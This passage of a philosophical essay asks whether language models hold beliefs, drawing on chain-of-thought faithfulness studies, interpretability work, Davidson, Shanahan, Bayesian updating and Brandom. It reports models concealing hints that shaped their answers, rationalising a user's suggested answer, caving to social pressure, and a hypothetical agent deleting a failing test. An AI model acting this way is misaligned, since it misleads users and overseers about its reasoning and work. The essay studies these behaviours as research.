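The explanation of the sum came after the answer, so it could not have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, so it is more likely to contain the reasons the answer is based on.

Lindsey and colleagues found that a model's written working sometimes matches the computation behind its answer. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, a graph of its internal computation showed it finding the square root of 64, which matched its written working. A harder problem required it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that five times this was 4. The cosine is about 0.76, and the graph showed that the model had reached 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed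 the suggested answer, the model's written working changed to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, suggested answers didn't affect the model's final answer.

The written 0.8 may well have helped produce the final 4, since the model processed it before answering. But the 4 had already led the model to write 0.8, so the 0.8 gave the answer no independent support. A written step can therefore help cause an answer and still misrepresent the basis for it.

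Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for the same problem on a larger scale, without looking inside the models. They asked multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, once without a hint and once with one of six kinds of hint pointing to an answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they inferred that the hint had influenced it and checked whether the model acknowledged this in its chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

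Young repeated the experiment with 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer for that question. One hint, which only moved that answer to the top of the list, rarely worked. The other five made a model switch to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young used two methods to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, Young searched for phrases such as "previous conversation", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and had a panel of three other models judge the remaining cases.

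| What the hint told the model | Times it switched | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (phrase search and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
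| This answer comes from a key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the row about the professor, the result depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. A model can mention an expert's view and then present its own argument as if that had settled the matter. This difference is important for the basing relation, because mentioning a fact is not the same as saying that one's belief rests on it.

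With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with an average of 69.7. Model size explained almost none of the variation (R² = 0.07). DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young thinks this is probably because the new hints were more explicit, the judge counted more things as acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed. The higher figures are therefore not evidence of progress since 2025. DeepSeek's two models can be compared more fairly because both were given the same test, and the newer one scored higher.

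*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) extends this kind of work to newer commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. It examines whether the written steps are necessary for the answer and whether they are sufficient. It reports, as Young does, that how developers train a model matters more than its size.

Young also searched for references to the hints and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought and 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though a final answer is often only a brief justification, and people giving one also leave out how they came to consider an idea. But a user who reads only the final answer usually couldn't tell that the hint had mattered.

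### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that tests of this kind count an explanation as unfaithful when it is only incomplete. A model's calculation is spread over thousands of numbers, and no readable text could include everything that affected the answer. An explanation that leaves out a hint may still be accurate about the rest.

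Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. By the usual standard, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought that led to a hinted answer were unfaithful. But when they replaced such chains with three dots, the answer often changed, in as many as 60 per cent of cases for one model and one kind of hint. Those answers depended on the written reasoning, even though it never mentioned the hint. They also found that a hint could influence the answer partly through the chain of thought without being mentioned in it.

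This is evidence that the written reasoning affects the model's answer. As the cosine example makes clear, it doesn't show that the model gave its real reasons. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument, and that argument leads it to the professor's answer, the answer does depend on the argument. But the model wrote the argument because of the opinion, and would have written a different one if the professor had preferred another answer.

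Their other test was to generate many chains of thought for the same question and see whether any of them mentioned the hint. If *n* of the chains led to the hinted answer and *c* of these mentioned the hint, the chance that a random selection of *k* chains includes at least one mention is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* things from *n*. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B scored close to 0.9 with 16 chains. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and for hints hidden in the formatting or the attached data, extra chains made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness.

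However, the formula can give a high score even when few chains mention the hint. If only 10 chains out of 100 mention it, the score for 16 chains is 0.84. So a high score shows that the model can mention the hint, but nine out of ten of its explanations may still omit it, and a user normally reads only one. Those explanations leave out the thing that changed the answer. Lack of room can't fully explain the omission, because Chen and colleagues found that chains were longer when the hint was missing.

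### Four identical pairs of stockings

People also misreport their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned the pair's position, and when asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

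Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain their own behaviour, they often rely on common ideas about what would plausibly cause it instead of observing what did. In several of their studies, outsiders who knew only the situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. Lindsey and colleagues say something similar about the model, that its explanation of how it adds comes from general knowledge of how people add.

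A language model's mistaken explanations don't show that it has no beliefs, just as the experiment doesn't show that the shoppers had no beliefs about the stockings. When the model added 36 and 59, the hidden cause of its answer supported the answer, whereas a stocking's position on the right has nothing to do with its quality. The hint experiments include cases of both kinds. A professor's opinion is some reason to believe an answer, even if the model doesn't say that it relied on that opinion. The fact that an automatic grader expects an answer is a reason to choose it, but only indirectly a reason to believe it.

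The comparison can also make models look more like people than they are. A person who adds 36 and 59 on paper and says that they carried the 1 is usually right because they were aware of doing it. Nisbett and Wilson's results are about causes that people aren't aware of. If a model has no states that it can both use and describe, all of its explanations, even the accurate ones, are like the shoppers' explanations.

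### What "why?" asks for

A defender of the model can say that these experiments are the wrong test of its explanations. Someone who asks why 36 and 59 make 95 usually wants to be shown that they do. Carrying the 1 shows this, and a list of features wouldn't, just as the physiologist's account of the woman at the barometer doesn't tell anyone whether it will rain. On this view, an answer to "why?" should give content that supports the claim, which a speaker can do without knowing anything about the mechanism that produced their belief.

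A justification for a belief often doesn't need to describe how the person reached it. A mathematician may guess a theorem, prove it a year later, and give the proof to anyone who asks why it is true. But Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got its answer, and it gave a false description of what it had done.

The reason a model gives for an answer can also both support the answer and be part of what produced it. In another of their examples, the model is given the case of a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and has to choose one further symptom to ask about. It chooses visual disturbances and explains that the case strongly suggests preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt doesn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed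 those features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which points to a disorder of the gall bladder or bile ducts.

Whether this matters depends on what the listener wants from the explanation. A nurse who wants to know whether visual disturbances are worth asking about can check the explanation against a textbook, regardless of how the model arrived at it. But to predict what the model would suggest for the next patient, the nurse needs the reasons its answers actually depend on. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test for this second purpose. The tester changes a factor in the prompt that the chain of thought called decisive, then checks whether the new answer is the one the reasoning implied. For example, if the chain of thought gave high blood pressure as the reason to suspect preeclampsia, the model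 should treat preeclampsia as less likely when the blood pressure is normal. The hint experiments work in the other direction, starting with a factor that affected the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. The paper also suggests using the test in training.

The defender is right that giving good reasons doesn't require insight into mechanism. But the basis of a belief is distinct from the reasons a speaker can give for it. A speaker who can only produce good arguments, whatever their belief is based on, is like Lehrer's lawyer. Whether that speaker must also answer to others for those arguments is a separate question.

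### States that a model can both report and reason with

People cannot report most of what goes on in their brains. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of the circuits that adjust a reader's posture. People can describe other states, such as a plan to go shopping, and also use them in reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues looked for states of this second kind in several newer Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

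They started from what a model is disposed to say. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ

Here *h*ₗ is the list of activations at one token in that layer, and *h*_final is the list in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would change the second. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand prompts, because in a single prompt a state may lead to a word for reasons specific to that prompt. Multiplying a model's activations by *J*ₗ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of the words that those activations tend to make it produce, now or later. They call this tool the Jacobian lens. It also gives a direction in the activations for each word, and they can swap one word's direction for another's while leaving everything else unchanged.

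Surprisingly, the model reasons with these directions. The way the lens was built gave reason to expect only that they would affect what the model says. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6. They made similar swaps in 50 two-step questions, and the answer fitted the new intermediate step 54 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are a better guide to how common such steps are than the Dallas example, which Lindsey and colleagues had picked because the tracing worked.

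In another experiment, they swapped the model's representation of "France" for that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap produced the correct answer for China each time. One representation therefore served as input to several different operations, which a chain of associations from France to Paris would not explain. Swaps were less reliable across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers. The expected answer ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

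To test whether the reportable part of a representation was special, they split representations of the unspoken step into a part built from a few of these word directions and the rest. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation. Swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the rest. The effect of swapping the rest fell to 6 per cent when they held the word directions fixed, so that the rest could not act through them. A similar split gave a similar result for reports. When the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, swapping the first part put the new item among its five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest.

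The model also uses information that it doesn't take from these directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the model has one representation of the language that guides its writing and a separate one that it uses to report the language and reason from it.

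This suggests how a model could describe its reasoning accurately without merely imitating human explanations. When Claude Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. If the model drew on those states to describe its working, it could report these steps truthfully. It might still have no access to how it added 4 and 17, just as we have no access to how we remember that 6 and 9 make 15. On this account, the model that added 36 and 59 had no reportable steps to describe, so it gave the explanation people usually give.

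Written reasoning may serve some of the same functions as these internal states. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. Accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero under the strongest version of this intervention. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. They suggest that the written steps hold results that the model would otherwise have to carry internally. If so, the answers to those problems depend on the written working.

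The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and a word such as "spider" does not amount to the claim that the animal in question is a spider. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but the main results come from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's own models. And a model that can name what it is thinking of may still fail to use that ability when someone asks why it gave an answer. To test this with the Dallas example, a researcher could replace Texas with California inside the model, let it answer "Sacramento", and then ask how it got there. The prompt would still say Dallas, so anyone explaining the answer from general knowledge would say the state was Texas. If the model said California, that would be good evidence that its explanation came from the same internal representation as its answer. The evidence would be stronger if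 the model could not have guessed California from the word "Sacramento".

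## The missing coin: being wrong and changing one's mind

A person who can report what they think can also report that they were wrong. Donald Davidson argued that nothing can have beliefs unless it can think that it was wrong. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding no coin. He stops believing the coin is there, but he is also surprised, and Davidson thought the surprise revealed something about what belief requires.

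### A dog, an oak and a missile

Davidson borrows a story from Norman Malcolm, another American philosopher. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm says that anyone watching would be right to say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Davidson asks whether, if the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree, or the reverse, but nobody knows how to tell which the dog believes. Davidson also doubts that the dog can think of anything as a tree. People who think of something as a tree believe many general things about trees, such as that they grow, need water and burn. No fixed list is required, but without any such beliefs there is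 no reason to say that a belief is about a tree. The university teaching notes *Donald Davidson* connect his essay with Wittgenstein's remark that a dog can expect its master to beat it but can't expect him to beat it tomorrow.

Davidson accepts that we explain what dogs do by attributing beliefs to them, and that we often have no better way. He denies that this makes the attributions true. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain a missile's movements than to say that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes that moving this way will let it do so. He might be justified in saying this, but he would be wrong. The missile moves as it does because its designers had that desire and those beliefs.

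A language model's answers are harder to explain this way. Its developers usually have no opinion about the question a user asks. The people who wrote its training text had opinions on many subjects, and a critic could say that those opinions explain the model's answers. But a model can also find an error in a file that its user wrote this morning, and nobody may have had a belief about that error before. Davidson left the case of computers open, including whether their origin is the only thing that keeps them from being rational.

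### From the coin to language

The example of the dog suggests only that there can't be much thought without language, as Davidson admits. To show that there can't be any, he offers what he calls an "argument", in quotation marks because he knows that it can be challenged at several points:

1. Anyone who has beliefs can be surprised.
2. Being surprised involves coming to believe that an earlier belief of one's own was false.
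3. So a believer needs the concept of a belief, which is the concept of a state that can be true or false, and therefore an idea of how things are regardless of what anyone believes.
4. Only a creature that communicates in language has that idea.

He distinguishes surprise from being startled, which requires no beliefs. He claims only that people must be able to think about their beliefs, not that they do so all the time.

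A dog that finds its bowl empty may stop expecting dinner there. Davidson grants that changing one's mind isn't yet surprise, so the dog meets the first part of his description of surprise and may fail the rest. Infants a few months old look longer at a scene in which a toy seems to have vanished from behind a screen. Their response depends on what they expected, unlike the response to a loud noise, so it would be hard for Davidson to say that they are only startled. The infant could simply be comparing its representation of the toy as behind the screen with what it then sees, which is that the toy isn't there. Both states are about the toy rather than about a belief.

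Slightly older children are a problem for the claim that changing one's mind goes with thinking one's old belief was false. In 1988 Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a sweet box that turned out to contain pencils. When asked what they had thought was in the box before it was opened, many three-year-olds said pencils. They had changed their minds but seemed unable to say that they had been wrong. Davidson's defenders can answer that the question is confusing, or that the children partly grasp the concept. Otherwise they would have to say that a talking three-year-old had no belief about the box.

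Davidson discusses at length one creature without language, which the philosopher Donald Weiss invented. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who has never met another creature. He heats a piece of metal and finds that he can't hammer it into shape. He tries again, paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and can reflect on them, but objects that Weiss's description already assumes this.

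To rule Arthur out, Davidson has to show that only communication could give him the idea of objective truth. Communication is certainly enough, because to disagree with someone about the coin, I have to consider the same claim as she does, and we both have to treat it as true or false of a world we share. But Davidson says he doesn't know how to show there is no other way, and offers an analogy instead. A person fixed to one spot could tell the direction of a distant object but not its distance. Someone who can move can take its direction from two places and work out the distance. Davidson thinks that two creatures who respond to the same object and talk to each other form a similar triangle, with language as its base.

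So the argument doesn't establish that animals and infants lack beliefs. It does identify an ability that many believers have, the ability to think of one's own view as mistaken. Language models learn from text in which people often write that they were wrong, so a model's saying that it was wrong is weak evidence that it has this ability.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can distinguish fact, belief and knowledge. The later journal version found that models may not reliably acknowledge a user's false beliefs, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). Suppose the coin is on the table, but a user writes, "I believe the coin is in my pocket. Do I believe that?" The right answer is yes. A model that answers no because the coin is on the table has mistaken a question about the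 user's belief for one about the coin, much as the three-year-olds answered a question about the box. But developers train models to correct false claims, so the error might reflect a habit of correcting people rather than a missing concept. The models tested are also old by late-2026 standards.

### Does belief aim at truth?

The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that beliefs aim at truth, and used this to explain why nobody can decide to believe something. If you knew you had made yourself think the coin was in your pocket because you wanted it to be there, you couldn't regard the result as a belief. David Velleman used the same idea to distinguish belief from other ways of accepting a proposition. Someone who assumes for the sake of argument that the coin is there also accepts that it is, but only a belief is regulated so as to be true. The person may regulate it deliberately, or part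 of their mind may have that function. On Velleman's view, animals and infants can therefore have beliefs even if they have never thought about truth.

Hernandez Flowerman, a philosopher at Bentley University, argues that if belief has a norm, language models are incapable of belief because of their structure. She distinguishes three groups of philosophers: those who deny that belief has any norms, those who accept that it may have one but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, and those who give the norm more force. She argues that her conclusion follows if either of the last two groups is right.

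One reason to agree is that pre-training teaches a model to predict false sentences as well as true ones. On Velleman's view, a state regulated only to fit the text would not be a belief. But developers also train models on mathematics problems with known answers and on programs that a computer can run, and this favours correct results. A model's states might therefore be regulated for truth on some subjects and for plausible text on others.

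Someone who thinks language models have beliefs could also say that what shaped a state doesn't determine which norm applies to it. People who learned their history from propaganda are still mistaken when what they learned is false. That is true, but we call them mistaken because we already regard their states as beliefs, and whether a language model's states are beliefs is the point in dispute.

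*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes a lower standard. It treats beliefs, desires and knowledge as undemanding states. Ordinary people often attribute these states to chatbots, and the paper counts this as some evidence that chatbots have them, though further facts could overturn it. It recommends more caution about attributing consciousness. A philosopher who thinks that belief is essentially subject to a norm will deny that it is undemanding, so the two sides partly disagree about what "belief" means.

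### When the test fails

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) sets a condition for belief that doesn't require a system to have the concept of belief. He says nothing counts as a belief about the world we share without the ability to "update beliefs appropriately in the light of evidence from that world". He contrasts this with Davidson's question of whether belief is possible without language. A language model plainly produces sentences, and Shanahan asks what else must be true for a sentence to express a belief.

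Shanahan distinguishes a bare language model from the larger system around it. The bare model has nothing outside itself to check its words against. An encyclopedia can contain the information that Burundi is south of Rwanda without believing it, and he thinks the same is true of the bare model. He also imagines a larger system that makes a guess about a picture, checks it, perhaps by asking a person, and is then retrained to avoid false guesses. He wrote that talk of belief would "perhaps be less problematic" for such a system. Most picture-reading systems of the time had fixed parameters and relied on correlations, so one that reported a dog might have been detecting a kennel.

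By 2026, agents that write computer programs routinely checked their guesses. Suppose a user asks one to fix a program that sorts invoices by date. The agent writes that the dates put the day first, changes the code to match and runs a test. The test fails because one invoice would then have a month number above 12. The software that runs the agent adds the error message to the agent's text, and the agent writes that the month must come first and corrects the code. The message comes from running the code on the invoices, and it would not have appeared if the agent's first guess had been right. The agent receives the message as text, which is also how people learn most of their geography.

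The agent's parameters stay the same, but the woman in an earlier example could still be moved by a reason even though she couldn't form lasting memories. The harder question is whether the agent updates appropriately. It could make the failure disappear by deleting the test or adding a line that deals only with the invoice in question, and its view about the dates might not change. Better evidence of revision would be that it also corrected two other files that read the same dates, without being told to. It should also keep its view if the test failed because the network was down.

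An agent that does these things meets Shanahan's condition for that question about dates. The programmer and the agent may disagree about why the test failed and run another test to settle it, which looks much like Davidson's triangle. Shanahan would still hesitate to use the word "belief", because people learn language through years of shared activity in a common world, and the agent did not. But he doesn't claim that the word could never apply to a system built on a language model.

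### How far to change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives an exact account of how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose the agent is 80 per cent sure that its correction is right. If it is right, the test will still fail 5 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons. If it is wrong, the test will fail 70 per cent of the time. The test fails, so the new probability should be

P(right | fails) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.18 ≈ 22%

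If the test had passed, the same calculation would have given about 93 per cent. Before running the test, the agent should give it an 82 per cent chance of passing. The probabilities it would reach after a pass and after a failure, weighted by the chance of each result, average to the original 80 per cent. An agent that would say "80 per cent" after either result isn't treating the test as evidence. If the agent reruns the test on the same code, and the cause of the failure can't have changed, a second failure adds almost nothing, so lowering the probability again would count the same evidence twice.

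A researcher can apply the rule to a model without knowing whether the correction is right, by asking for all four probabilities and checking whether they fit together. If the model gives the first three figures above but still gives 60 per cent after the failure, its answers are inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder cite a 2026 paper on such inconsistencies, *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) ask whether norms of coherence apply to language models at all. If they don't, a model whose probabilities are inconsistent has broken no rule.

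A user's objection is also evidence, and the same rule applies. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure of an answer, and an expert user objects to 60 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. After an objection, the model's confidence should fall to (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), which is 60 per cent. If the user objects equally often to right and wrong answers, its confidence shouldn't change. Repeating an objection five times without a new argument adds little evidence.

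*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) asks whether language models hold "anything akin to core commitments", and examines how they abandon well-supported positions under social pressure. Giving up such a position to someone who merely insists would break the rule. It would also differ from the failing Davidson described, because the model would say it was wrong without good reason to think so.

A model that gives way to a user may be humouring them or playing a part, or it may really have changed its view. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, met the same problem when they looked for clear examples of models deceiving people. They found that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts what it said elsewhere may be honest both times. They also think it is unclear whether a model playing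 a deceptive character is trying to deceive anyone.

They compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues recommend testing models in a similar way, by changing the situation slightly and seeing how the behaviour changes. If a model concedes that a bridge is 300 metres long and not 400, a researcher could later ask it how long it takes to cross the bridge at a given speed. If the model still calculates with 400, it was probably only being polite. If it uses 300, it may have changed its view or may still be playing a role, and the researcher would need to try further variations to tell which.

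### Who changed their mind?

The agent that corrected the dates may make the same mistake in a new conversation tomorrow. Whether it changed its mind today depends on what "it" refers to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls the states of these systems "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which lets him ask what has them without first deciding whether they are real beliefs.

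One candidate is the trained model, the parameters that every conversation shares. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report three reasons Chalmers gives against it. A model is an abstract mathematical function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between conversations to fit a single character. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) also reject the model as a whole, on interpretationist grounds. They look for the thing whose behaviour can be predicted well from a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. Smolin and Wilder's branching test, in which a model's answers depended partly on what it had just written, supports their conclusion.

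Developers can change a model itself by training it further. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that training models on immediate reactions that stemmed from one core belief changed much more than those reactions. The idea comes from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, who held that a person's reactions at several levels express the same underlying belief, though two elements of his account didn't carry over to the models. The wider effects are a reason to think that some belief-like states belong to the model, but those states could also belong to a character that the training made the model more likely to adopt.

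A particular computer is a worse candidate for the believer. One conversation may run first in New York, then in Texas, then in California, and each machine handles many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison with the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Many machines around the world run the cart, but it is still a real thing that a customer can fill and empty. Similarly, the believer might be a "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines. But companies sometimes switch models mid-conversation, so Chalmers prefers a "thread", a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last.

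The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these. He argues that only the transcript and the unchanged parameters link one step of a conversation to the next, and that these links are too weak for anything with a mind to persist. Beckmann and Butlin answer that attention carries much more than the transcript from one token to the next. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the 101st, 8 attention units in each of 80 layers can draw on 100 earlier tokens. That makes 64,000 connections, each carrying 128 numbers. A new model that takes over halfway through doesn't inherit these connections, which is why Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

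Birch could reply that the stored numbers contain nothing extra, because an engineer can delete them and calculate them again from the transcript and the parameters. But Beckmann and Butlin's point is about how the model produces later steps. It ordinarily uses what it calculated about the invoices ten lines earlier, rather than starting from the words alone each time. This gives its states some continuity, though it is hard to say how much a believer needs.

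The last candidate is the persona, the character that the model presents. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which training a model on insecure computer code made it behave like a broadly "evil" character on unrelated subjects. Such results suggest that models contain stable bases for whole characters. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously both the view that the believer is a persona within a single conversation and the view that it is a persona of the model in general. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that if, as on Dennett's view, something has beliefs when treating it as having them works well enough, then characters in conversations plausibly have beliefs. But a conversation can include more than one character, as in Lampinen and colleagues' script, where the truth readings switched with the speaker.

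Davidson's kind of surprise requires the same believer to have held the old belief and to notice its contrast with the new one. The virtual instance that fixed the invoices comes closest, because its earlier claim about the dates is still in the text when the error message arrives. A note saved for tomorrow's conversation could pass on the correction, and on some views the same believer would continue into that conversation. If the developers instead retrained the model on thousands of similar invoices, tomorrow's instance would read the dates correctly from the start, without having been wrong about them or having found anything out.

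## The parrot that says "red": belief as a position in the practice of giving reasons

A trainer can teach a parrot to squawk "red" whenever someone shows it a red thing, and the bird may eventually be right as often as a person would be. Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who developed Sellars's ideas into a general theory of language, argues that the parrot still doesn't believe anything is red. A person who calls a tie red takes a position among other speakers, who can hold her to the claim, ask for reasons and draw conclusions from it. Davidson thought that only creatures that communicate have beliefs. Brandom goes further and says that having a belief is having a position of this kind.

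### Coloured, and not green

The parrot reliably responds to a difference in its surroundings, as a thermostat does. *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (2018) describes Brandom's scale, which puts such simple performers at the bottom. Rational beings, who give and ask for reasons, come next, followed by logical beings, who also have a vocabulary for spelling out the reasoning that rational beings simply do. Critics doubt that a being could be rational without also being logical in this sense.

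The parrot doesn't have the concept of red, however accurate it becomes, because it does nothing with "red" except say it. Having the concept requires grasping at least some of its implications. For example, if a tie is red, it is coloured and isn't green all over, and if it is scarlet, it is red. Sellars held that words describe objects, rather than "merely label" them, only because they place the objects "in a space of implications".

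Inferentialism is the theory that a word's meaning lies in such connections. In *Computation and its Connotations*, on his blog deontologistics, the philosopher Pete Wolfendale explains that the important connections are mostly material inferences, which depend on what the words mean and need no extra premise. An example is the inference from "Los Angeles is west of New York" to "New York is east of Los Angeles". Speakers also need to connect language to perception and action. Someone who sees rain and says that it's raining makes what Sellars called a language-entry move, and someone who hears this and picks up an umbrella makes a language-exit move. Inference connects the two kinds of move. Wolfendale argues that a blind biologist can understand the word "tiger" without being able to recognise one by sight, but not without knowing that tigers are animals.

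It doesn't matter that the parrot can't explain how it recognises red. Brandom uses the example of people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex very reliably but often can't say how they do it. A sorter who says "male" still knows that the chick isn't female and will never lay eggs. An employer who knows her record also has a good reason to take her word.

### Keeping score in a tie shop

Brandom describes conversation with four terms:

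- A commitment is what a claim binds a speaker to, including consequences that the speaker hasn't noticed.
- An entitlement is the right to make the claim. A speaker can have it by giving a reason, by being a reliable observer, or by relying on someone else who has it. Many claims carry it by default until somebody produces a reason for doubt.
- Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other.
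- Scorekeeping means keeping track of what each speaker, oneself included, is committed and entitled to. Every new claim changes the score.

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars describes a tie salesman, John, whose shop has just installed electric lights that make a blue tie look green. Suppose John shows the tie to a customer, Anna, while his colleague Tom, who already knows about the lights, listens.

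| What happens | John's commitment | Is he entitled to it, on Anna's score? | On Tom's score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John looks at the tie and tells Anna that it is green | Green | Yes | No |
| Tom says that it is blue, because he saw it in daylight | Green | In doubt | No |
| John says he can see that it is green, and Tom explains about the lights | Green | No | No |
| They take the tie into the street, and John says that it is blue after all | Blue | Yes | Yes |

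Anna and Tom start with different scores because Tom knows something that Anna doesn't, and there is no official score to consult. Tom's remark about the lights doesn't show that John is mistaken, since the tie could still be green. It only removes John's right to conclude that the tie is green from how it looks. Until he withdraws the claim, he is committed to something he has no right to say.

When John corrects his claim that the tie is green, other claims have to change too. If Anna had told her husband, on John's word, that the tie would match his green jacket, she should now take that back. John should also reconsider the other ties he called green that morning. If a parrot on the counter had squawked "green" at the same tie, Tom could have retrained it, but he couldn't have asked it to withdraw anything, because its squawk hadn't ruled out "blue".

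### A standing, and what guides the speaker

Brandom often writes of "doxastic commitments", commitments to something's being so, where other philosophers would write of beliefs. Such a commitment resembles a debt. If John owes his bank £500, something in his brain stores that fact and helps to get the money paid, but that brain state is not the debt. Someone who had never borrowed could have a similar brain state and would simply be wrong about owing money. On this view, no internal state is a belief by itself. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, finds the same thought in Wittgenstein, who wrote that God could have looked into our minds without seeing there whom we were speaking of. So a truth probe could at best find a state that helps a system keep track of its commitments.

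Liars are a difficulty for this view. If John tells Anna that a polyester tie is silk, he is committed to its being silk, and she can demand her money back on that basis, but he doesn't believe it. Brandom can answer that John acknowledges a different commitment in what he does, for example when he refuses to pay the supplier the price of silk. That seems right, but then we have to find out what John believes by looking at what guides his conduct, as dispositionalists and representationalists already do. The Muscovite who hid his opinion of Stalin's purges raises the same problem, because nobody else could count that opinion among his commitments. A follower of Brandom can say that the Muscovite learned to hold himself to claims because others had once held him to his, and that he now keeps score of his own commitments in private.

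The theory is more convincing about what makes a state a claim, with implications and incompatible alternatives, than about which claims a particular person accepts. An engineer who wants an AI system to report its beliefs honestly also needs to know which claims the system accepts, because something other than its excellent public record of commitments could be guiding it.

### What a language model can do with "red"

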